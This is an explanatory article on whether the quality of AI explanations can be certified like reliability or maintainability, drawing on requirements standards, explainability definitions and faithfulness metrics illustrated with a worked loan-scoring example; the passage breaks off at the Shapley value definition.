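# Can the quality of AI explanations be certified as a nonfunctional requirement?

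## What a nonfunctional requirement is and what certifying one takes

A functional requirement states what a system must do, and a nonfunctional requirement states how well it must do it. Engineers routinely write nonfunctional requirements such as reliability and maintainability into contracts, along with a test that determines whether the supplier has met them. Buyers and lawmakers now also want AI systems to provide explanations, meaning information that helps people understand why a system produced a given output. The question is whether anyone can specify, measure and certify the quality of these explanations the way engineers do for reliability.

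Most people who want this assurance can't check the explanations themselves. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system would like to know that the region highlighted on a scan drove the diagnosis. A regulator oversees far more systems than its staff could examine in detail. An applicant who is refused a loan gets a list of reasons but no access to the model. The developer's word doesn't help much, because an accurate explanation and a merely plausible one can look identical to the reader.

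### Requirements and acceptance criteria

The international standard on requirements engineering, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2018), defines a requirement as a statement that expresses a need along with its constraints and conditions. In an example from the standard, which the course page *Requirements fundamentals* reproduces, a radar must detect targets out to 100 nautical miles at sea state 1. If the requirement didn't specify the sea state, the supplier and the buyer could each run a fair test and get different results.

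*System Requirements Definition*, by Katz, Wheatcraft and Ryan, gives examples of both types of requirement for a coffee maker. The functional requirement is that the machine must not brew when the jug is missing, which anyone can test by removing the jug and pressing start. The nonfunctional requirement is that the machine must last at least three years. No single trial can settle this, because it is a quality of the whole machine over time. *Chapter 1* of SWEBOK, a reference guide to software engineering, similarly says that a finite set of test steps can validate a functional requirement, while nonfunctional requirements constrain the solution as a whole.

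This makes it easy to write nonfunctional requirements that nobody can test. SWEBOK gives "the software shall be reliable" as a bad example and a probability of fatal error below 10⁻⁸ in any hour of operation as a good one. The checklist in NASA's *How to Write a Good Requirement* lists unverifiable words, including "sufficient", "adequate", "user-friendly" and "clearly". A requirement that a system "clearly" explain its outputs in "sufficient" detail would fail that check because it uses two of these words.

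A vague requirement becomes testable when it has an acceptance criterion, which specifies the measure, threshold and test method for deciding whether the supplier has met it. ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2023), standard 25010, provides a vocabulary for such criteria. It divides product quality into nine characteristics, including reliability and maintainability but not explainability, and one of its intended uses is to help people identify acceptance criteria. Katz and colleagues recommend setting the criteria for success when writing the requirement, partly because doing so exposes requirements that nobody could verify.

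Under NASA's checklist, a requirement must also state what the buyer needs and leave open how to provide it. "The system shall use explanation tool X" breaks this rule. An inspector could quickly confirm that the tool is installed without learning whether its explanations are good.

### Who does the checking

Conformity assessment is the general name for showing that something meets specified requirements. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary standard numbered 17000, allows the "something" to be a product, a process, a service, a person or even a claim, and distinguishes three positions from which to assess it:

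- A first party provides the object, or is the object. A developer that tests its own system is a first party, and so is an outside consultant whom the developer hires and controls.
- A second party has a user's interest in the object. Buyers fall here. So do regulators that enforce consumer protection law, which may surprise readers who think of a regulator as neutral.
- A third party is independent of the provider and has no user interest.

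A statement that the requirements are met is a declaration if a first party makes it and a certification if a third party does. In accreditation, a third party attests that an assessment body is competent and impartial. ISO/IEC adds that a statement of conformity does not in itself provide a legal guarantee.

A certificate can be no more informative than the requirement it is based on. ISO/IEC allows specified requirements to be detailed or general, so an assessor can properly certify that a company has a procedure for producing explanations. That certificate would not show whether any particular explanation is accurate.

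In EU law, a harmonised standard is a European standard that the European Commission has requested and then cited in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows it gets a presumption of conformity with the corresponding legal requirements. The AI Act, like much EU product law, relies on this presumption.

### Reliability, where the arithmetic works

ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2026), a January draft of the companion standard on measurement, defines mean time between failures (MTBF) as operation time divided by the number of failures. It puts MTBF in its top category, for measures to always use.

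Suppose a contract demands an MTBF of 1,000 hours, demonstrated at 90% confidence in a test that allows no failures. The simple division is no help here, since a successful test has zero failures to divide by. The tester instead assumes that failures arrive at a constant rate. A system whose true MTBF is $\theta$ hours then survives $t$ hours without failure with probability

$$P(\text{no failure in } t) = e^{-t/\theta}$$

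"90% confidence" means that a system which falls short of the requirement has at most a 10% chance of passing anyway. The hardest inadequate system to catch is one that only just misses 1,000 hours, so the tester sets

$$e^{-t/1000} = 0.10 \quad\Rightarrow\quad t = 1000 \times \ln 10 \approx 2303 \text{ hours}$$

That is about 96 days of continuous running. Under the same assumption, ten identical copies could each run for 230 hours instead. A test plan that allows one failure needs about 3,890 hours in total to give the same confidence.

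The test is harsh on suppliers. A system with a true MTBF of 10,000 hours, ten times the requirement, still fails about one time in five, and a supplier who wants a 90% chance of passing needs a system with an MTBF of nearly 22,000 hours. But both sides can calculate these odds before they sign, so they know what the test can establish and how often it will pass a system that falls short or fail one that meets the requirement. An outside laboratory could also run the same plan.

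Even reliability can't always be certified by testing alone. For SWEBOK's requirement of less than 10⁻⁸ fatal errors per hour, the formula gives a failure-free test of about 230 million hours, or some 26,000 years. Nobody can run one system for that long, so the case has to rest largely on other evidence, such as analysis of the design. The formula also assumes a constant failure rate, which is doubtful for software because a bug causes a failure only when a particular input arrives. If the test never includes that input, the measured reliability will be excellent despite the bug.

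### Maintainability, where it mostly doesn't

Maintainability is the more useful comparison for explanations. The ISO/IEC draft defines it as the capability of a product to be modified effectively and efficiently "by the intended maintainers", which makes the maintainers part of the definition. The same code might take its original author an hour to change and a new contractor three days, and both figures would be correct.

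The available measures are mostly proxies. One counts how many components can change without affecting others. Another is the share of modules that follow the required coding rules. A third is the share of modules whose cyclomatic complexity (the number of independent paths through the code) stays below a limit. Each project or organisation sets that limit, which may differ between programming languages. The draft places the complexity measure in its lowest category, for measures of "unknown reliability". A more direct measure compares the time a modification took with the expected time, but the expected time comes from historical data or industry averages, so the score depends on whose data the assessor uses.

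Organisations still write maintainability requirements and hold suppliers to them. NASA's checklist calls for measurable and verifiable maintainability requirements, just as it does for reliability. Perfect measurement therefore can't be the standard for explanations, because maintainability wouldn't meet it either.

Explanations resemble maintainability in another way. Groen, Deters and colleagues, in *Requirements for cross-cutting qualities*, observe that the need for an explanation depends heavily on the user and the explanation's purpose. A sceptical user may need a detailed account of how the system reached its answer, while a carefree one needs to hear about the system's limitations. Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2022), in *Explainable software systems*, class explainability as a nonfunctional requirement (NFR) and consider it difficult to elicit, negotiate and validate, "just like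 other NFRs". That seems right, but it doesn't settle which of those NFRs explanation quality is closest to, or whether every aspect of it is equally hard.

### Five conditions for a certifiable requirement

A reasonable bar for certification has five parts. The list combines material from the standards and guides above, none of which sets it out in this form.

1. **The attribute is defined.** ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148 describes a requirement as expressing a need in a specific, precise and unambiguous manner. Two parties who read "a good explanation" should have the same property in mind, for the same audience.
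2. **A valid measure exists.** ISO/IEC 25010 calls for "validated or widely accepted measures" whenever possible. The number has to track the attribute, and being easy to compute is not enough.
3. **The threshold can be justified.** NASA's checklist asks whether tolerances are defendable, and what the worst consequence would be if someone doubled or tripled them. The coffee maker's three years has an answer of this type: the machine should outlast its warranty.
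4. **An independent assessor would reach the same result.** ISO/IEC 17000 defines testing as determining a characteristic according to a procedure. If the verdict changes with the person who follows the procedure, third-party certification adds little to the developer's own declaration.
5. **The result still holds after the system is updated.** ISO/IEC 17000 provides for surveillance, meaning repeated assessment to keep a statement of conformity valid, and for withdrawal when the object no longer meets the requirements. An AI model that its developer retrains every month puts a lot of weight on this condition.

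Reliability does well on the first four, at least for moderate targets. An update can introduce new faults, so the developer may have to repeat the test, but developers know how to do that and what it costs.

Complexity scores, used as a proxy for maintainability, are reproducible and easy to keep current. Two assessors who run the same tool on the same code will get the same number, and rerunning the tool after an update takes almost no effort. The proxy's weakness is validity, because the assessors may agree perfectly on a number that is a poor measure of how hard the code is to change. Explanations carry a similar risk, since software can compute many scores about an explanation, and people can easily mistake exact agreement on a score for evidence that it measures the right thing.

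Meeting one condition also doesn't always make up for failing another. A buyer can accept a threshold set partly by convention, as many engineering thresholds are, but it is much harder to see what a certificate would mean if nobody had defined the attribute.

### The kinds of explanation

Whether a requirement on explanations can meet these conditions depends partly on the explanation's form. Suppose a lender's model scores loan applications from 0 to 100 and the lender approves scores of 60 or higher. The average applicant scores 65. One applicant scores 45 and asks why.

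A **feature attribution** gives each input feature a number for its share in the output. Two widely used methods are LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) and SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the application, runs the model on each, and fits a simple formula to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. In the simplest version, the explanation is that formula's slopes, for instance "two points lost per extra €1,000 of debt". SHAP divides up the 20-point gap between this applicant's score of 45 and the average of 65. Suppose the model has two inputs, debt and income, and the expected score is 53 when only the debt is known and 61 when only the income is known. Adding debt first lowers the expected score by 12 points for debt and then 8 for income. Adding income first lowers it by 4 for income and then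 16 for debt. SHAP averages over the two orders, which gives debt −14 and income −6. The two methods' numbers for debt need not match, because LIME's is a local slope and SHAP's is a share of the gap.

A **rationale** is a subset of the input features marked as important, without numerical scores. Rationales are common for text. If a model classifies a film review as negative, the rationale might be just the words "dull" and "overlong".

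A **counterfactual** describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, with €6,000 of debt instead of €9,000, the applicant would have scored 61 and got the loan. Anyone with access to the model can check this by entering the altered application. However, many counterfactuals are usually true for the same decision, and a higher income might also have been enough here. A correct counterfactual can also be useless to an applicant who can't make the change.

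All three are normally post-hoc explanations, produced by a separate method after the model has given its output. An **inherently interpretable model** doesn't need such a method because people can read the model itself. For example, a lender might use a rule that refuses anyone whose debt exceeds 40% of income or who missed a payment in the past year. The applicant can follow the rule to the decision, and there is no separate explanation that could misdescribe the rule. A 400-line rule list is also open to inspection, but it is so long that few applicants would read all of it.

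## How explainability is written as a requirement

Researchers in requirements engineering, the field that studies how to work out and write down what a system must do, considered certification early on. In *Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement*, Köhl, Baum and colleagues (2019) noted that people who demand explainability often don't make clear what they mean by it. They offered a definition with blanks that engineers fill in for each project, and gave a "standardized certification process" as their long-term goal.

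### A definition with blanks

*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) compares this definition with several later ones. Slightly reworded, the definition is that an explanation is information that makes any representative of a target group G understand a subject X with respect to an aspect Y when they process it in a context C. A system is explainable if some means M can produce such an explanation for that group in that context.

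*Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems*, by two of the same researchers (Bohlender and Köhl, 2019), illustrates a simpler version with a car's navigation system. The driver wants the fastest way home, but the route leaves the freeway and rejoins it at the next junction. The driver doesn't know that the system has received a traffic message about an accident on the stretch in between.

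Here the system is the navigation software, the subject is the route, and the aspect is why the route avoids that stretch. Whether the driver can force the system to stay on the freeway is a different aspect, which the manual might cover. A requirement that doesn't specify the aspect can easily miss what people need. *Peeking Outside the Black-Box*, by Droste, Deters and colleagues, describes image recognition software for skin cancer. A dermatologist needs to know why the software gave one diagnosis rather than another, while a patient may need to know what a medical term means, how to submit a usable photo, or what happens to the photo afterwards.

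The target group determines what form the information should take. The log of traffic messages contains the relevant fact and might satisfy an engineer, but the average driver needs something like an accident symbol on the map. A "representative" is someone with the group's typical knowledge and abilities, so one driver who can't read maps doesn't disqualify the symbol. Context covers constraints such as limited time, so a paragraph of text might explain the detour to a passenger but be useless to someone driving at 120 km/h.

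The means of explanation can be the system itself, a second system or a human expert. A buyer can leave the means unspecified, which fits NASA's rule that a requirement should state what is needed, not how to provide it.

The remaining two words, "information" and "understanding", are harder to define. Bohlender and Köhl use "information" only for what is true, so a made-up story about roadworks wouldn't count, however convincing the driver found it. They also require actual understanding, not just the feeling of it. They suggest measuring effects, such as whether an engineer can find and fix a bug after reading an explanation of it, but warn that giving the engineer the fix would have the same effect without any understanding. They admit that their general notion of understanding is vague and leave it to each application domain to make it concrete. The filled-in blanks therefore largely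 define the attribute, but they don't include a way to measure it.

### What users want and what explanations cost

The definition also doesn't help a buyer decide which explanations to require. The obvious approach is to ask users. Chazette and Schneider (2020), in *Explainability as a non-functional requirement*, surveyed 107 people in Brazil and Germany about a navigation system that suddenly proposes a different route from the usual one. Some answered for both a phone and a built-in car system, giving 127 answers. In 72% of these, the respondent was interested or extremely interested in an explanation. But 66% of the participants wanted explanations only on demand, and another 28% only when something exceptional happened. The disadvantage they mentioned most often was unnecessary information, followed by annoyance.

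The 72% probably overestimates real demand. Deters, Reinhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Explanation Needs*, point out that people tend to say yes when offered a particular explanation, because accepting seems to have no downside. Requirements researchers call this the "why-not mentality". Open questions avoid it but force people to imagine what they might have wanted, which introduces a different bias. In an earlier study, some of the same researchers made explanations available at every point in a system and recorded which ones people opened. That seems much better evidence, but it requires writing all the explanations first, including those nobody opens.

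Explanations do have costs, and some of them fall on other requirements in the same contract. Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2021), in *Exploring Explainability*, reviewed 229 papers, held two workshops with experts, and catalogued 57 qualities that explainability may affect. Many of the effects are positive. Explanations help developers find bugs, for example, and help auditors see whether a system made a mistake. The catalogue also includes these conflicts:

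- Explanations can disclose personal data or trade secrets, and can help people attack or game the system.
- Producing them takes computing time and memory, and building the feature adds to development cost.
- They can overload the interface, distract users in critical situations, and lead users to agree with a wrong suggestion.

A lender that tells applicants exactly which figures led to their rejection helps honest applicants, but also anyone who plans to falsify the next application. If a contract sets a target for explanations but none for privacy, security or response time, the supplier can meet that target by making the others worse.

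### From "makes" to "contributes to"

Chazette and colleagues also proposed a new definition, which they finalized in a workshop with philosophers and psychologists. It has similar blanks, but the explainer now "enables" the addressee to understand, where Köhl and colleagues had written "makes". They kept this wording in the extended version they published in 2022. In Chazette's 2023 doctoral dissertation, an explanation "contributes to" understanding.

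Leue and colleagues adopt the weakest verb because, they argue, explaining is usually a back-and-forth and one piece of information seldom clears up everything. Two other definitions in their comparison still use "makes", but they describe making a subject "interpretable" or "understandable".

The verb matters a lot to a tester. Suppose the test is one question about the explanation, which each participant gets right or wrong.

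If an explanation must *make* any representative member of the group understand, one representative participant who answers the question wrong shows that the requirement is not met. No sample could prove that this requirement, taken literally, is met. Even showing with 90% confidence that 99% of the group understands would take 230 participants in a row without a mistake, because $0.99^{n}$ first falls below 0.10 at $n = 230$.

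If the explanation must *enable* understanding, a participant's wrong answer does little to show that it failed the requirement. The supplier can reply that the explanation made understanding possible but the participant didn't read it carefully.

If the explanation must *contribute to* understanding, the tester needs a comparison group that gets no explanation, and any improvement counts. If 40% of people answer correctly without the explanation and 41% with it, a trial with roughly 50,000 people in each group would have a 90% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A supplier who could afford the trial would then have good evidence that the explanation contributes to understanding, even though 59% of the people who read it still answered incorrectly.

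The weakest verb is therefore the most natural one for an experiment, but it is of little use in a contract unless the parties add a minimum improvement, which none of the definitions includes. Chazette and colleagues argue that framing explainability as understanding makes it measurable, because questionnaires and usability tests already exist. These methods do produce scores, but someone still has to decide what score is good enough.

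### Function or quality

Explainability is usually classed as a nonfunctional requirement, but Habiba, Bogner and Wagner (2024), in *Towards Explainability as a Functional Requirement*, call it "an essential functional requirement" after considering the perspectives of the law, end users and machine learning engineers. If they are right, the comparison with reliability and maintainability puts explainability in the wrong category.

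The lender in the loan example could require that "the system shall show three reasons for each refusal". This is a functional requirement. A tester can check it by submitting an application that is sure to be refused and counting the reasons, but a system that picks three reasons at random from a list of twenty would pass.

The other sentence, "the reasons shall be accurate, and applicants shall understand them", describes a quality, like the coffee maker's three-year life. Random reasons should fail it, provided the tester can check accuracy.

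Both labels seem right, each for its own sentence. Chazette and colleagues describe how engineers translate an abstract quality goal into concrete functions, called operationalizations, and then evaluate whether those functions achieve the quality. Their reference model for explainable systems likewise has phases for requirements analysis, design and evaluation. A separate quality framework, which Chazette published with other co-authors in 2022, links explainability requirements to their dependencies, characteristics and evaluation methods. On this account, displaying three reasons is one way to operationalize explainability, and engineers still have to evaluate the quality after the display works.

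Treating explainability as a functional requirement has a practical advantage. Chazette and Schneider found in the literature that development teams rarely address nonfunctional requirements, because these look complex and projects are short of time and money. A team can schedule and finish a functional requirement such as "show three reasons". But a certificate that the reasons are displayed, like one for a company's explanation procedure, would not establish that they are accurate.

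### Ten requirements, R0 to R9

Leue and colleagues break explainability into one overall requirement, R0, and nine supporting requirements. They hope that uniform terms will help with standards and eventually certification.

| Requirement | What must hold |
|---|---|
| R0 Explainability | The system is explainable for a given group, context and subject |
| R1 Producibility | The explaining system has some means of producing explanations |
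| R2 Understandability | The information contributes to the understanding of any representative of the group |
| R3 Presentation | Representatives can comprehend the form of the explanation |
| R4 Content | Representatives can interpret its content |
| R5 Correctness | The explanation is deducible from provably correct models of the system and its context |
| R6 Goodness | The explanation is correct and measurably helps representatives understand |
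| R7 Timing | The explanation can come before, during or after the event |
| R8 Scope | The explanation can cover a single case or the system's general behaviour |
| R9 Modelability | Engineers can model the user, the context, the system and the explanation |

A supplier could demonstrate R1, R7 and R8 in an afternoon, because they are close to functional requirements. R2 has the problem with "contributes to" described above. R5 and R6 are the difficult ones, and R6 includes R5.

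R5 makes sense for the systems that Leue and colleagues have in mind, which engineers build from explicit models. In one of their scenarios, an emergency driver approaches a junction that he can't see properly and asks a traffic management system for a safe way through. If engineers built the system from a model they proved correct, the explanation can follow from that model step by step.

A learned model has no such design. In the loan example, the developers chose the inputs and the training procedure, but nobody decided that this applicant's debt should lower the score by 14 points. There are two obvious ways to attempt R5 anyway. One is to treat the trained network itself as the system model. This description is exact, and "the score is 45 because these million multiplications come to 45" does follow from it, but it fails R4 because no applicant could interpret that explanation. The other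 is to fit a simpler model that people can follow, as LIME does. But the simpler model is an approximation, so a deduction from it can be wrong about the original.

Some cases avoid the dilemma. A lender's short rule list, even one learned from data, can serve as its own system model. And running any model is enough to establish a single counterfactual about it. So R5 looks achievable for some learned models and for some narrow claims about others, but not in general for answering applicants who ask why they got their score.

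The demand for provably correct *context* models is a problem even for the traffic system. In another scenario, the system reroutes a commuter around roadworks. If the roadworks ended an hour ago and nobody updated the data, a flawless deduction still gives a false explanation. Leue and colleagues concede that context models cannot be completely correct, because they all idealise, but they do not change the wording of R5.

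They also write both demands into the definition, so that an explanation becomes "provably correct" information that "measurably contributes" to understanding. Under this definition, a LIME output for a complex model would not count as even a weak explanation. This seems like a mistake for certification, because an assessor grading explanations needs a definition that includes bad ones. R6 also doesn't specify a measure, a minimum amount of help or a test. R0 to R9 are supported by a qualitative analysis and two invented traffic scenarios, so they work better as a list of things to specify than as criteria for certification.

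### Help with the wording

Engineers have little guidance on writing down explainability requirements, even when they know what they want. In *Elicitation and Documentation of Explainability Requirements in a Medical Information Systems Context*, Kücherer, Gerasch and colleagues reviewed the literature and found much more on eliciting these requirements than on documenting them. They developed a template and tried it on a system that tracks the phases of a surgical operation.

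*From Quality Properties to Practice* (Obaidi, Droste and colleagues, 2026) tests whether help with the wording makes a difference. The researchers collected 24 candidate properties of a well-written explainability requirement from the literature and from interviews with three developers. They merged or dropped a few, and twenty practitioners rated the remaining 21 for usefulness. The final guideline has ten core properties: unambiguity, clarity, understandability, verifiability, readability, structuredness, singularity, objectivity, terminological clarity and completeness. For verifiability, the writer should specify measurable criteria such as times, counts or percentages.

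Correctness is not among the ten, although the practitioners often chose it as one of their top five. Obaidi and colleagues excluded it because nobody can tell from a requirement's text whether it meets the stakeholder's needs.

A tool built on the guideline uses a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to draft a requirement, score it on each property and suggest fixes. Six practitioners each wrote three requirements by hand, using the guideline, and then three with the tool. The average time per requirement fell by 23.5%, from 1 minute 51 seconds to 1 minute 25 seconds. Eighteen software developers then rated the hand-written and tool-supported versions on scales from −3 to +3. The median rating for how well the wording would help them implement the requirement was 1.5 for the hand-written versions and 2 for the tool-supported ones. The median for quality of formulation was 1 for both. Neither rating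 differed by a statistically significant amount between the two versions.

These samples are too small to support much. The six always worked by hand first, so some of the saving may come from practice. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of tool time to manual time runs from 0.43 to 1.00, so the data fit anything from a saving of more than half to none. The 18 raters' judgments of the two versions didn't differ significantly, but a study of this size could miss a moderate difference. The raters judged only the wording, and nobody built a system from these requirements or tried to test one against them.

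One requirement written with the tool called for in-app explanations to make a mathematics app's interface "easier to understand". It didn't specify which parts of the interface were confusing, when the explanations should appear, or how to verify the result, even though verifiability was one of the properties the tool checked.

### One requirement, from vague to testable

Suppose a buyer of the loan model starts with the requirement "decisions shall be explainable". No model could fail it, because any output might count as an explanation for somebody.

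The blanks are easy to fill in. The system is the version of the scoring model in use on the day of the test, so a retrained model needs a new test. The aspect is why an application scored below 60. The group is applicants who were refused and have no financial training, and the context is that they read the explanation once, at home, without help. The buyer does not specify the means of explanation.

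The result still mixes several demands, and the guideline's property of singularity calls for one per requirement. Split up, with a threshold for each, it might read:

1. With every refusal, the system shall show the applicant three reasons, each naming one entry in the application, within five seconds.
2. In at least 95% of refusals, the three named entries shall be the ones that lowered the score most.
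3. After reading the reasons, at least 80% of refused applicants shall pick, from four altered versions of their application, the one that the model scores highest.

The five-second limit in item 1 helps keep explanations from hurting performance. Naming only three entries reduces the risk of overloading the reader or disclosing too much. A tester can check item 1 with a batch of applications that are certain to fail.

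Item 3 also has a workable test, because the tester can find the right answer by running the model on all four versions. With 100 participants, the tester could set the pass mark at 86 correct answers. An explanation that only 80% of the group understand well enough would then pass about 8% of the time, and one that 90% understand would pass about 93% of the time. The two sides can work out these odds before they sign, as they can for reliability. But many people would guess without any explanation that less debt means a better score. To show that the explanation helped, as R6 requires, the tester needs a second group who see the refusal without the reasons, and the buyer needs to set a minimum gap between the groups, say 20 percentage points.

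| Slot | Entry in the example | Basis for the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Aspect, audience, context | Why the score was below 60; refused applicants; one reading at home | Blanks from Köhl and colleagues, filled by the buyer |
| Measure of understanding | Picking the altered application that scores highest | Bohlender and Köhl suggest measuring effects; the task is invented |
| Threshold for understanding | 80%, and 20 points above no explanation | **Open.** Leue and colleagues ask only for measurable help |
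| Test of understanding | 100 readers, at least 86 correct | Arithmetic, once the threshold exists |
| Measure of accuracy | Which entries "lowered the score most" | **Open.** R5 has no procedure for a learned model |
| Threshold for accuracy | 95% of refusals | **Open.** The number is invented |

The buyer could defend an invented threshold as a convention, or replace it after a pilot study. The missing measure of accuracy is a more serious problem. The phrase "lowered the score most" is incomplete because an entry lowers a score only relative to a baseline, which could be the average applicant, applicants who only just got the loan, or the same application after a small change. Unless the contract specifies the baseline, two honest assessors could examine the same refusal and name different entries.

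## Faithfulness and how it is measured

The loan contract required that a refused applicant be shown the three entries that lowered the score most. Researchers would call this a demand for faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation represents the model's behavior on the input explained. They have proposed many formulas for measuring faithfulness, any of which the buyer could consider for the measure the contract lacks. But each formula leaves choices to the tester, and those choices can change which explanation scores best.

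### Faithful, plausible, accurate and fair

People find a plausible explanation convincing, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, gave the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness its usual form, building on earlier uses of both terms. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge has no reason to doubt it.

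Asking people whether an explanation looks right doesn't test its faithfulness, because anyone who could judge that would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Comparing the explanation with reasons that people marked as correct doesn't work either, because those reasons show what the model should have used, which may differ from what it did use. Jacovi and Goldberg also reject using people's performance with the explanation as a measure of faithfulness. They describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because the explanations look more convincing when the model is right, but the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

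DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, found that an explanation method can agree better with people while being less faithful to the model. They assembled seven text datasets in which people had marked the passages that support the right answer. They then scored words by LIME and by attention weights, which are numbers inside a network that control how much it draws on each word. Attention agreed better than LIME with the human markings on five of the seven datasets. LIME did better on all seven when the researchers tested faithfulness by removing the highest-scoring words and measuring how far the model's confidence fell. Researchers had often treated attention as a built-in explanation, and Jacovi and Goldberg use it as a warning that claims of built-in explanation need testing too.

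Faithfulness is also separate from the model's accuracy. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gives an example in which a network labels a photo of several sheep as a cow. The paper's explanation method highlights the one black sheep, which helps explain the error. If a model recognises cows by the grass around them, a faithful explanation highlights the grass. A tester who expected it to highlight the cow would wrongly mark it down.

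*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) counts an explanation that correctly shows a model's bias as faithful. If the lender's model deducts points for living in a certain postcode, a faithful explanation names the postcode. A certificate of faithfulness would therefore also be no evidence that the lender treats applicants fairly, though it might help someone show unfair treatment.

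Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that anyone will produce a strictly faithful explanation, because an explanation simplifies the model and so must be wrong for some inputs. They call instead for measuring faithfulness by degree, and for a way to tell when an explanation is faithful enough for practical use. This suits a contract, which can set a minimum level of faithfulness below perfection if there is a scale for measuring it.

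### Tests that alter the input

Some explanations can make predictions themselves, such as a short rule list that stands in for a complex model. For these, *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) defines faithfulness by how closely the explanation reproduces the model's outputs over a set of inputs $\mathcal{X}$:

$$\sum_{x \in \mathcal{X}} \mathcal{L}\big(f(x),\, E(f,x)(x)\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's output, $E(f,x)(x)$ is the explanation's prediction, and $\mathcal{L}$ is a penalty for the gap between them. If the penalty is 1 for each disagreement and the rule list disagrees with the model on 60 of 1,000 applications, the total penalty is 60.

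Rationales and feature attributions don't predict anything in this direct way, so testers alter the input and watch what the model does. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, sort eight such tests into three families:

- **Dependence:** disturbing the features that the explanation names should change the output.
- **Retained support:** those features should be enough to keep the output, or disturbing the others should leave it unchanged.
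- **Correspondence:** the attribution numbers should match the sizes of the changes.

These tests all use only the model's inputs and outputs. Two networks that compute the same function through different internal steps would therefore get identical results, even though Jacovi and Goldberg's definition refers to the model's "true reasoning process". The tests also require the explanation to be a list of features or a set of numbers, so they don't directly fit the reasons a language model writes in prose. Researchers have developed other methods for those.

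A very small model is enough to show how the families work. Suppose a lender computes a refusal score as

$$s = 0.1 + 0.6\,(M \text{ or } C) + 0.2\,H$$

where $M$ stands for missed payments, $C$ for a high card balance and $H$ for a short credit history. The 0.6 penalty applies once if the applicant has either of the first two problems, and having both adds nothing more. The applicant has all three problems and scores 0.9. For now, "removing" a feature means changing it to the favourable value, so that removing missed payments gives an applicant who never missed one.

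### Taking the named features away, or keeping only those

DeYoung and colleagues define two tests for a rationale $R$. Comprehensiveness belongs to the dependence family and measures how far the score falls without the rationale. Sufficiency belongs to the retained-support family and measures how far it falls when only the rationale remains:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R}) \qquad \text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x^{R})$$

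A good rationale has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency.

For the rationale "missed payments", sufficiency is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2, because an applicant with missed payments and no other problem scores 0.7. If the tester instead removes the missed payments and leaves the rest, the high card balance still triggers the penalty, so the score stays at 0.9 and comprehensiveness is 0.

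The full application scores 0.9. If the rationale is "short history", an applicant with only that problem scores 0.3, so sufficiency is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. Removing the short history from the full application lowers the score to 0.7, so comprehensiveness is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2.

| Rationale | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 0.2 | 0 |
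| Short history | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Missed payments and high card balance | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| All three | 0 | 0.8 |

"Missed payments" is the better single reason by sufficiency, but "short history" is better by comprehensiveness. Missed payments alone would produce most of the score, but this applicant's score doesn't depend on them because the card balance has the same effect. Shanklin and colleagues use a four-feature model to prove that such reversals can occur between any two of sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity (a test from the correspondence family).

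The bottom row of the table shows another problem. The rationale that names everything does best on both tests, although it tells the applicant nothing about which problem mattered. Fair comparisons need rationales of equal length. DeYoung and colleagues handle this by cutting each list of word scores to the average length of the human-marked rationales in the dataset. They also report an average over several lengths,

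$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|+1}\sum_{k=0}^{|\mathcal{B}|}\big[s(x)-s(x^{\setminus R_k})\big]$$

where the sets $R_k$ contain the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words, and the first term, with nothing removed, is zero.

The OpenXAI toolkit has a related pair of tests that add random noise to features instead of deleting them. The prediction gap on important features (PGI) disturbs the $k$ highest-ranked features, and the prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU) disturbs all the others. Both use the average size of the change:

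$$\text{PGI}_k \text{ or } \text{PGU}_k = \mathbb{E}\big[\,|s(x)-s(x')|\,\big]$$

where $x'$ is the application with noise on the relevant features. A good explanation has a high PGI and a low PGU. Because of the absolute value, a feature gets the same credit under PGI whether disturbing it lowers the refusal score or raises it.

For images, Petsiuk and colleagues follow the whole ranking. Their deletion test removes pixels from most to least important and plots the probability of the predicted class against the fraction removed. Their insertion test starts from a blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order. If $S_t$ is the top fraction $t$ of the pixels, the two scores are the areas under the curves:

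$$\text{deletion} = \int_0^1 s(x^{\setminus S_t})\,dt \qquad \text{insertion} = \int_0^1 s(x^{S_t})\,dt$$

A small area is good for deletion and a large one is good for insertion. The loan model has only three features, so each curve has four points joined by straight lines:

| Order of importance | Deletion: scores | Area (lower is better) | Insertion: scores | Area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
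| Missed payments, card balance, history | 0.9, 0.9, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.1, 0.7, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.63 |
| History, missed payments, card balance | 0.9, 0.7, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.57 |
| Missed payments, history, card balance | 0.9, 0.9, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.1, 0.7, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.70 |

The last order ranks worst of the three on deletion and best on insertion. This is because the score falls quickly only if the tester removes both missed payments and card balance early, but it rises quickly if the tester adds either one early, even if the other is added last.

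### Checking the numbers in an attribution

Correspondence tests need attribution numbers, so the loan example first needs some. The Shapley value of feature $i$, the quantity that SHAP estimates, is

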